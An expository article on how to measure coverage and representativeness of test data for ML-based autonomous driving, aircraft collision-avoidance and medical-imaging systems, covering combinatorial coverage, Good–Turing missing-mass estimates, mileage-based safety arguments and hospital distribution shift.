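A test set can contain night frames and foggy frames but no foggy nights. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore look at only $k$ conditions at a time, usually two or three. Their score is

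$$\mathrm{cov}_k=\frac{\sum_{g}\min(n_g,\,w_g)}{\sum_{g} w_g},$$

where $g$ runs over every possible combination of values for every choice of $k$ conditions, $n_g$ is the number of test frames with that combination, and $w_g$ is the number required.

For a small example, take light (day or night), weather (dry, rain or fog) and road (city or motorway), and require one frame per pair. There are 6 pairs of light and weather, 4 of light and road, and 6 of weather and road, or 16 in all. Suppose the test set has five kinds of frame:

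| Light | Weather | Road | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | City | 3 |
| Day | Rain | Motorway | 3 |
| Night | Dry | Motorway | 3 |
| Night | Rain | City | 3 |
| Day | Fog | City | 2 |

The last row adds only two pairs because the first row already has a city street by day. The score is 14/16, or 87.5%. The missing pairs are fog at night and fog on a motorway, so a single frame of a foggy motorway at night would raise the score to 100%. The set would still lack 6 of the 12 full combinations, including rainy motorways at night, so a detector that failed only in those conditions would pass.

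With 20 three-valued conditions, there are 1,710 pairs of values and 30,780 triples. (Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 triples, apparently by mistake.) Each frame covers 190 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen frames can cover them all, but that is far too few to estimate a small failure rate. The number of frames required for a combination, $w_g$, can be larger than one. Experts give each value a weight and multiply the weights, so if night has weight 3 and fog has weight 2, the set needs six frames of foggy nights. Cheng and colleagues interpret these weights as relative importance. Because the weights are not frequencies in use, a set that meets every requirement can still have the wrong proportions.

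### Coverage of scenarios

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two types of coverage for recorded traffic. Type I concerns whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD, and Type II whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings.

They measure type I with tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". If $N(L,C)$ is the number of scenarios of category $C$ with tag $L$, the score is the average of $\min(n,N(L,C))/n$ over all tags and categories, where $n$ is the number of examples wanted. They extracted ten scenario categories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and used 18 tags. With $n=10$ the score was 100%. With $n=100$ their published counts give about 96.6%, mainly because lane changes by the car under test were rare. All 18 tags concern the types, positions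 and movements of vehicles, so a tester can't infer from the 100% score that the data include rain or darkness. Capping the counts at $n$ removes nearly all information about frequency. For example, the score gives equal weight to the categories "following a cruising vehicle", with 102,308 cases, and "merging into an occupied lane", with 819.

One type II measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. This share was about 75%, and in the remaining moments no surrounding vehicle fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the score to 100% without any new data. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" can do the same, and that false detections also raise the score. Two other measures count the nearby vehicles that take part in at least one scenario, which helps find interactions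 that the categories leave out.

### Features that a network has learned

A list of named conditions omits any that its writers didn't think of. Input distribution coverage, a method by Dola and colleagues, instead uses features that a variational autoencoder learns from the images. According to *TEASMA* (2023), the method divides each latent feature into ranges and counts how many combinations of ranges the test images reach, taking a few features at a time. If the autoencoder has ten latent features with five ranges each, there are 1,125 pairs of ranges from different features to cover. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that the group later used latent combinations to generate diverse and rare test inputs.

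This score gives rare and common combinations the same weight. If two latent features are independent and normally distributed, both lie between 0 and 1 about 250 times as often as both lie between 2 and 3, but each of these combinations adds one to the count. The method also works only for images from the same distribution as the autoencoder's training set, because the autoencoder may give a new kind of image a misleading code.

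Other methods measure activity inside the network under test. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of the network's neurons that at least one test input activates. It can saturate quickly. If each image activated a random 30% of the neurons, ten images would activate about 97% of them. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that earlier research had found little correlation between neuron coverage criteria and test suite quality, and proposes measuring the distribution of each layer's outputs instead. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) reports that none of the test generators it reviewed checked whether the new inputs followed the training distribution. A generator can therefore raise neuron coverage with images that no camera would record.

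### Distance from the distribution in use

Representativeness measures compare the proportions in the test set with those in use. The easiest to interpret is the total variation distance,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_c|\pi_c-\theta_c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of condition $c$ in the test set and $\theta_c$ its share in use. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of conditions. If the error rate within each condition is the same in the test as in use, the overall error rates can differ by at most $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ times the gap between the highest and lowest error rates.

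The distance is 0.40 for set A above and 0.001 for set B. Set B underestimates the error rate by 0.03 percentage points, the most that a distance of 0.001 allows. That gap is harmless if the required error rate is 1%, but it is three times the permitted rate if the requirement is one error in 10,000. A small distance is therefore not enough to support a strict reliability claim if the test set lacks a dangerous condition.

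The shares in use are usually uncertain themselves. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, published in November, treat them as unknown and estimate them from a sample of operation combined with a prior belief. If the prior share of condition $c$ is $y_c$, the prior counts as much as $s$ observations, and $n_c$ of $n$ recorded scenarios show the condition, then the estimate is

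$$\hat\theta_c=\frac{s\,y_c+n_c}{s+n}.$$

They let $s$ range from 5 to 20 instead of choosing a single value, and report an interval. Suppose experts expect fog 2% of the time and 100 records contain none. The estimated share of fog is then between 0.10% and 0.33%, and the interval narrows as records accumulate. The distance from the test set is also an interval.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a synthetic numerical example with five factors (weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed). Each factor has two values, which gives 32 joint conditions, and the model includes some dependencies, such as weather on road type. The test set has 1,600 scenarios, in which they deliberately included extra adverse weather, city roads, night, heavy traffic and low speeds. The distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they conclude from this that the set is highly representative.

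That conclusion doesn't fit the set-up. The extra sampling raises the share of adverse weather from 30% in the assumed operating mix to about 38%, so the distance from that mix must be at least 0.08. The published distances are almost exactly proportional to $s$, which would happen if the "operational" counts had the same proportions as the test set. The example therefore appears to compare the test set with itself, apart from a slight shift towards the prior. The interval also leaves out sampling error. Even a random sample of 1,600 scenarios would typically lie about 0.05 from the true mix of 32 conditions. The method is still sensible for showing how much a result depends on prior belief, but it hasn't yet been tried on a larger, realistic dataset.

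### An aircraft collision-avoidance dataset

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues examined 1.97 million rows of logged data from earlier simulated encounters between aircraft. One neural network advises pilots to climb or descend, and another advises them to turn. As in Christensen and colleagues' tests, the networks take only a few numbers as input.

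The procedure checks representativeness first. For each parameter, the developer specifies a target distribution, preferably from operational data, and divides the range into bins. Every bin must contain at least one row of the test set. The developer then compares each bin's share of the rows with its target share, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Cramér's V, a chi-squared statistic adjusted for sample size. Both are zero for a perfect match, and Stefani and colleagues propose counting a KL divergence of at least 0.5 or a V of at least 0.4 as a failure.

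| Network | Parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Relative altitude | 89.7% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Vertical | Own vertical rate | 64.4% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Vertical | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Horizontal | Distance | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal | Bearing | 99.4% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | 95.3% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
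| Horizontal | Other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Four parameters failed on KL divergence, but only one of them also failed on V. The disagreement may come from how V was calculated. The altitude data lie mostly within 500 feet of level, while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The formula printed in the paper could not give a V as low as 0.17 for such a mismatch. Most of the reported values fit if the calculation also divided the chi-squared statistic by the number of bins minus one. Without that division, the V for altitude would be about 1.7, and all four parameters would fail on both measures.

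An empty bin makes KL divergence infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a probability of one in a million. An empty bin with a target share of 1% then adds 0.09 to the score, but it would add 0.16 if they had chosen one in a billion. They also tried an ordinary chi-squared test, but with so many rows it rejected even the distribution of time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but rows from the same encounter are not.

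The failures don't show that the data differ from real encounters, because the target distributions were assumed. Stefani and colleagues chose a normal distribution for altitude, though they concede that realistic encounters cluster near small relative altitudes. They also check each parameter separately, so a dataset could pass even if every combination of parameters were in the wrong proportion, as with night and rain in the two-fleet example.

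To assess completeness, the group refers to a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which requires at least one row in every relevant combination of bins, not just in every pair. For the vertical network, 100 bins for altitude, 32 for the aircraft's own vertical rate and 60 for time give 192,000 combinations. The method removes about 60% of them as impossible or not critical. For example, shortly before the closest approach, only aircraft at similar altitudes can still come into conflict. The method then lists the remaining empty combinations so engineers can simulate them. This is practical with three varying parameters, but ten parameters with 30 bins each would give about 600 trillion combinations.

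The August paper puts representativeness first because correcting the proportions means adding data, which changes the mix of combinations. But adding data can't remove combinations the test set already covers, while filling rare ones does change the proportions. It would be simpler to keep two test sets, a random one for estimating the failure rate and a complete one for finding faults.

### Gaps in driving datasets

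Two recent studies looked for missing conditions in public driving data. One of them, *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025), turned part of the nuPlan dataset into graphs of roads and vehicles, with one snapshot every half second, and searched them for nine patterns. The car was on a roundabout in 287 of 179,144 snapshots from Singapore and 50 of 72,480 from Boston, which is less than two and a half minutes of driving in Singapore and 25 seconds in Boston. Another 5,457 snapshots from Singapore and 1,618 from Boston matched none of the patterns. One of these seemed to show a car park.

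Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, matched the recorded positions in two datasets to OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and ten in TruckScenes, which was recorded from a truck in Bavaria. The area within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt has 33 roundabouts open to trucks and 49 tram crossings. They report that bridges and underpasses with height limits are largely absent from current perception datasets, and they found no large public dataset recorded from a city bus.

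A map makes such gaps easy to find and helps a team to plan where to record. It doesn't show how often trucks use each roundabout, so it can't supply the weights for a failure rate. Temporary roadworks are harder to plan for, since neither the map nor most datasets label them. (Conditions absent from every dataset need a different approach.)

### Does high coverage predict reliability?

There is little evidence that higher coverage scores predict smaller errors. Braat and colleagues trained a network to plan a car's path on data from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston. They scored each Boston scene by how often its combination of patterns occurred in the training data, and reduced the score for complex scenes. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only −0.09 to −0.10, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in errors. The share of badly missed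 paths rose between the lowest scores and the middle ones. The experiment is only indirect evidence about test sets, because it concerns the training data's coverage and the score mixes coverage with complexity.

A model from software testing also suggests that coverage is only weakly linked to finding faults. In this model, which Stefani and colleagues cite in their companion paper, a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, disturbs the program's state and produces a visible error. Filling a bin achieves only the first. If a detector fails on 5% of foggy nights, a single foggy-night frame will probably not reveal the problem, even though it counts as full coverage of that bin.

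A convincing study would have to compare test sets of equal size, because larger sets usually have higher coverage and also find more failures. It would also have to track how the tested systems perform in use to show that coverage predicts reliability. In their 2025 review, de Gelder and colleagues write that the validation of scenario metrics needs more research.

### Choosing recorded inputs to label

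If the main obstacle is getting labels, a tester can record inputs during use and choose which of them to label. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to check a network it has bought on its own patients. Scans are plentiful, but finding out whether a growth is malignant may take a biopsy. The task is to label $n$ of the $N$ recorded inputs and estimate the accuracy on all $N$ as precisely as possible. The tester doesn't need to model the input density, because the recorded inputs already appear in the proportions found in use.

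As in the earlier example of flagged frames, the tester can save labels by grouping the inputs by some quantity $Z$ that helps to predict errors. If $H$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(H\mid Z)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb E[H\mid Z]).$$

Labelling each group in proportion to its size removes the second term, and labelling more examples from the groups whose results vary most reduces the first.

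Suppose a network is confident on 90% of the recorded frames, and errs on 0.5% of those and 15% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1.95%. Labelling 1,000 random frames estimates this rate with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Labelling 640 confident frames and 360 others, and weighting their error rates by 90% and 10%, reduces the standard error to 0.31 points. Simple random sampling would need about 1,940 labels to match that.

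Li and colleagues found that grouping by confidence worked very well when the network suited the new site, but lost most of its advantage when the network did not, which is when testing matters most. The estimate remains unbiased, but it needs more labels. They therefore used the outputs of the network's last hidden layer instead of its confidence. Their algorithm divides each neuron's range into sections and picks a sample whose distribution over these sections is close to that of the whole recording. In their experiments, this needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision. Because the algorithm picks the sample by optimisation, the usual binomial confidence interval doesn't strictly apply.

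DeepEST (Guerriero et al., 2021) selects more of the inputs that the network is likely to get wrong. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) explains that DeepEST then corrects its estimate for the unequal sampling, and that developers can use the errors it finds to improve the network. Weighting each labelled input by the inverse of its selection probability is a form of importance sampling, but it doesn't require estimating a density ratio because the tester sets those probabilities.

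All these methods estimate the error rate on the recording, so the recording has to be a fair sample of use. If a car saves video only when the driver brakes hard, even perfect labels for every frame would give only the error rate during hard braking.

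## How much data would reveal the rare conditions?

Even a fair sample of use may contain no example of a rare condition if the recording is too short. Nobody can list the missing conditions from the recording, but statisticians can estimate their total probability, which they call the missing mass.

### Conditions seen exactly once

If $N_1$ conditions occur exactly once among $n$ observations, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of the conditions not yet observed, is $N_1/n$. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on estimating this probability at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

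For example, a fleet operator might log 200 separate encounters with objects lying on the road:

| Object | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Cardboard or plastic | 96 |
| Tyre fragments | 54 |
| Branches | 28 |
| Dead animals | 12 |
| Ladder, mattress, bucket | 2 each |
| Sofa, surfboard, canoe, fallen traffic light | 1 each |

Four kinds of object appear once, so about 4/200, or 2%, of future encounters should involve a kind of object that is not in the log.

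To see why this works, take a condition with probability $p$. It is absent from all $n$ observations with probability $(1-p)^n$, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the missing mass. It occurs exactly once with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to $N_1/n$. These two amounts differ only by a factor of $1-p$, which is almost 1 for a rare condition. The calculation needs no assumption about how many conditions are missing.

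*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that each extra observation changes the missing mass by $-2N_2/n^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of conditions seen exactly twice. With three such conditions in the log, 50 more encounters would reduce the missing mass from 2% to about 1.25%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the missing-mass estimate to all conditions with fewer than some minimum number of examples. In this log, conditions seen never or only once account for an estimated $(N_1+2N_2)/n$, or 5%, of encounters.

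These are rough figures. The standard error of the Good–Turing estimate is approximately $\sqrt{N_1+2N_2}/n$, here 1.6 percentage points, so the true missing mass could be close to zero or as high as 5%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about $0.61/n$, so guaranteeing a typical error of one in a million for every possible distribution would take about 600 billion observations. The error is much smaller when few conditions appear only once or twice. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without some assumption about the distribution, no method can reliably estimate the missing mass with a small relative error. For instance, if every condition in a log appears at least twice, the estimate is zero even though the missing mass may be positive.

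The estimate also depends on what counts as an observation and what counts as a condition. At 30 frames a second, a sofa in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames. An operator who counted each frame as an observation would find no condition that appeared exactly once and would estimate the missing mass as zero. If every distinct image counted as its own condition, nearly all of them would appear once and the estimate would be close to 100%. Rossberg (2026) points out that dividing traffic into more scenario categories makes more of them rare, so a complete dataset requires more data.

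### Ten thousand rare conditions

Conditions that are individually negligible can be common in total. If there are 10,000 rare conditions, each with a probability of one in a million per mile, a car meets one of them about every 100 miles. The probability that a particular one has not appeared after a million miles is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%.$$

About 3,700 of the conditions are then still unseen, and a new one turns up roughly every 270 miles. After ten million miles, fewer than one remains unseen on average.

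Finishing that quickly depends on all the conditions being equally common. Suppose instead that 250 conditions each have a probability of one in 100,000 per mile, 2,500 have one in a million, 25,000 have one in ten million and 250,000 have one in 100 million. The total is still one encounter per 100 miles, and each group contributes a quarter of it.

| Miles driven so far | Miles to the next new condition, equal frequencies | Miles to the next new condition, unequal frequencies |
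|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | 270 | 180 |
| 10 million | 2.2 million | 310 |
| 100 million | Practically never | 1,100 |

When some conditions are more common than others, increasing the driving from one million miles to ten million less than doubles the distance between new conditions. The additional driving mostly repeats conditions the fleet has already encountered.

### Counting deaths instead of conditions

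A different approach is to ignore the conditions and count failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. If the probability of a failure in any mile is $F$ and $R=1-F$, the probability of $n$ miles without a failure is $R^n$. Showing at confidence level $C$ that the failure rate is no higher than $F$ therefore takes

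$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

failure-free miles. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true fatality rate equalled the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. More frequent outcomes take far fewer miles to measure. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires about four million injury-free miles.

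Like any direct sample from use, this method also counts deaths in conditions that nobody has listed.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the total had passed 300 million by late October. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) says it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

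Waymo has thus passed 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if there were no deaths. Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries, and show 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. That is a 95% reduction, which implies that Waymo had about three. If one person had died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and with three deaths it would be about 710 million. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury than its human benchmark, an 82% reduction that is too large to be due to chance.

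### What 300 million miles leave open

A particular condition that arises once per 100 million miles wherever the fleet drives has about a 95% chance of appearing within 300 million miles. If the fleet drives that far without encountering the condition, it is unlikely to be more common than once per 100 million miles. The same limit does not apply to all unseen conditions combined, because there may be a great many of them.

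The miles also come mostly from a few places. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of Waymo's total up to June, and the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand, according to Quartz (2026). Atlanta contributed 8.6 million miles. A local condition that arises there once per ten million miles has a 42% chance of not having appeared in that distance.

Some rare conditions, such as earthquakes, depend on time rather than distance driven, so a thousand cars in a city will not encounter the next one any sooner than ten cars will. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled. For estimating the missing mass, the power cut was a single observation. Waymo had announced 100 million driverless miles by July 2025 and has now reached 300 million,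 but the roughly 200 million miles added since then cover little more than a year of such events.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles up to March, and its fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. If Waymo updated the software monthly, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even if no one died, those miles would show only that the version's fatality rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

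Treating each version as an entirely new driver is probably too pessimistic, but someone has to justify how much of the earlier record still applies. A reply in the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the calculation as a check on claims, because a claim is certainly too optimistic when the mileage would be too small even if nothing changed.

A software update invalidates less of the record of what the cars encountered. How often sofas lie on the road doesn't depend on the software, and the operator can run a new version of the detector on the old frames. Old miles therefore keep much of their value for estimating the operational input distribution, provided that the routes and sensors stay the same.

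### Has every type of scenario appeared?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, compare the collection of traffic data to collecting pictures of footballers. The coupon collector's problem asks how many pictures someone must buy, on average, to own every type. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$ and there are $N$ types, the answer is

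$$\int_0^\infty\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx .$$

A tester doesn't know how many types of scenario exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one hypothetical type with probability $p_{\text{new}}$ and scale down the other types' probabilities so that the total is still 1. They simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times. The required sample size $S$ is the number of draws within which a chosen share of the simulations, such as 99%, finish. If the tester has recorded more than $S$ scenarios without meeting an unknown type, data collection can stop.

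In one invented example, a motorway catalogue has 45 types and 50,000 recorded scenarios. If $p_{\text{new}}$ is one in 10,000, $S$ is 46,561, so the recordings are sufficient. If $p_{\text{new}}$ is one in 100,000, $S$ rises to 512,982 and collection must continue.

When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, it is almost always the last to appear. The simulation then reduces to Kalra and Paddock's formula, with an appearance of the new type in place of a failure, and $S$ is about $4.6/p_{\text{new}}$ for 99%. (This gives 460,500 for the rarer type, so the published figure is about 11% too high, perhaps because of rounding in $p_{\text{new}}$.)

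Hauer and colleagues conclude from the first calculation that, with 99% probability, no new type as common as one in 10,000 exists, but the calculation shows only that any particular type that common would have had at least a 99% chance of appearing. It also does not rule out large numbers of rarer types. If traffic included 1,000 types with a probability of one in 100,000 each, they would make up 1% of all scenarios. After 50,000 scenarios, about 600 of them would still be missing, yet the catalogue would count as complete at the one-in-10,000 level. The Good–Turing estimate would reveal the problem. About 300 types would have appeared exactly once, giving an estimated missing mass of 0.6%, which matches the true value.

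Hauer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method assumes that scenarios are independent, and they give no rule for choosing $p_{\text{new}}$. Recording more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. If software groups the scenarios automatically, the number of types depends on how it measures their similarity.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman's main argument is about what happens when developers drive, wait for failures and fix them. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles.

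| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen during the test | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs improve safety by only 1%. Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that cars will also need to detect surprises and remain safe when they meet them.

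An operator could tell which case applies long before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, each car would have encountered about 100 surprises. If there were 100 kinds in total, only about 37 kinds would have appeared exactly once, and many others would have recurred. If there were 100,000 kinds, practically all 100 surprises would be different.

It is uncertain whether real surprises have such a heavy tail, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after the phrase. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) offers some support. It fits a power law, in which the probability of extreme events falls off slowly, to recordings of human and automated driving from several continents. Crash rates simulated from the fitted model were consistent with real ones. However, this evidence concerns how drivers behave, not how many kinds of object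 or situation a camera will record.

In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that many surprises are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross if necessary, and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding up a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A training set may include plenty of people, poles and stop signs without enough examples of either situation. Koopman thinks that robotaxis will need remote human assistants for a long time. However, an assistant can help only if the car recognises that it needs help, and networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

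The argument is weaker if a network handles most new conditions correctly. A car that has never encountered a canoe on the road may still brake for it, and Waymo's low injury rate suggests that most unfamiliar conditions do not end in injuries. Koopman also defines any mistake without an equipment fault as an edge case, a situation under-represented in the training data. With that definition, nobody can measure the frequency of edge cases separately from the car's failure rate. To use the missing mass in a reliability claim, an assessor needs to define the conditions without reference to the network's errors.

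### How rare is a long-tail dataset?

Some developers now publish datasets that contain only unusual driving. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) has 4,021 segments, about 12 hours, for testing networks that plan a car's path directly from camera images. Waymo selected situations with a frequency below 0.03%.

If that percentage refers to segments, which last about 11 seconds on average, a situation just under the limit occurs about once every ten hours of driving, or every 250 miles at 25 miles per hour. Koopman's surprises, by contrast, occur at most once every 100 million miles. The limit is also only a maximum, so situations that occur every 300 miles and every 30 million miles both qualify.

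*HERMES* (2026) adds its own labels to the collection, which it describes as including vulnerable road users, hidden objects and unusual behaviour that standard driving datasets under-represent. Some of these may still be common in operation, as snow is in a Finnish winter. Like other selected datasets, the collection can reveal a network's weaknesses, but the error rate measured on it is not the failure rate in ordinary driving.

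### Searching, simulating and generating

Developers can get far more examples of rare conditions by searching for them or simulating them than by sampling at random. Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, describes a tool called Meteor that searches millions of hours of recordings for examples of a suspected weakness. A second tool, Genario, simulates targeted scenarios.

A search finds only what someone thought to look for, and the number of clips it returns is not a frequency. An operator could estimate the frequency by searching complete logs and measuring what share of cases the search misses. If a search of a million hours finds 240 genuine cases and detects 60% of those that exist, the true number is about 400, or one per 2,500 hours. Checking the 60% figure takes the most work, because people would have to review about 125,000 hours of randomly sampled video to find 50 cases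 to test the search against.

Accelerated simulation can estimate the probability of a rare event, but only from input frequencies that are already specified. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) used importance sampling to estimate crash probabilities on a motorway between 2 and 20 times faster than by plain random simulation. Their estimate depends on an assumed distribution of ordinary traffic behaviour. If that distribution contains no canoes, the simulation will never produce one. The choice of density model for the tail can also change the estimate fortyfold, as it did in the cut-in study.

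Generated images have a similar limitation. Koopman expects them to help with some unfamiliar combinations but not to be enough. A developer could generate 10,000 pictures of canoes on roads and find that a detector misses 30% of them. Even if the pictures were perfectly realistic, unlike the simulated fog, the effect on the overall miss rate would depend on how often canoes occur. The log above contains one canoe in 200 encounters, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that are canoes runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. At a 30% miss rate, canoes would add between 0.004 and 0.8 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

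A cautious assessor can assume that the detector misses every object that nobody has thought to generate, and add the whole missing mass to the miss rate. With the log of 200 encounters, this adds about 2 percentage points, and perhaps as many as 5. The assessor can reduce this allowance by logging more encounters, but not by generating more pictures.

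## Is there a single distribution to estimate?

More data improve an estimate only if they come from the distribution the network will operate on, and a log from one city may not represent another city well. Studies of hospitals and roads show that inputs differ a great deal between sites and error rates often differ with them.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUC.

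| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop.

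The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. In about 73% of the image pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH, so a network that recognises the hospital can rank those pairs correctly without detecting disease. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

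A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even one hospital can contain two input distributions.

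To isolate the effect of patient mix, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled images but only 0.641 in Indiana.

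Some of the difference in prevalence comes from the labels. Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two.

### Tumour slides from five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of changes in distribution, cut the slides into small patches and trained networks to detect tumour in them. Three hospitals supplied the training data. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from those hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital left out of training. Half the patches from each hospital contained tumour, so differences in tumour frequency can't explain the drop. *WILDS* cites earlier work that identifies staining, the dyeing of tissue before scanning, as the main source of variation between hospitals. Three training methods meant to reduce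 dependence on the hospital scored between 59.5% and 68.4% at the left-out hospital, below the 70.3% from ordinary training.

The gap may not be typical. According to *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025), the benchmark's designers chose the fifth hospital for its distinctive staining. Its 85,054 patches also come from only ten slides. A rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) got 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others.

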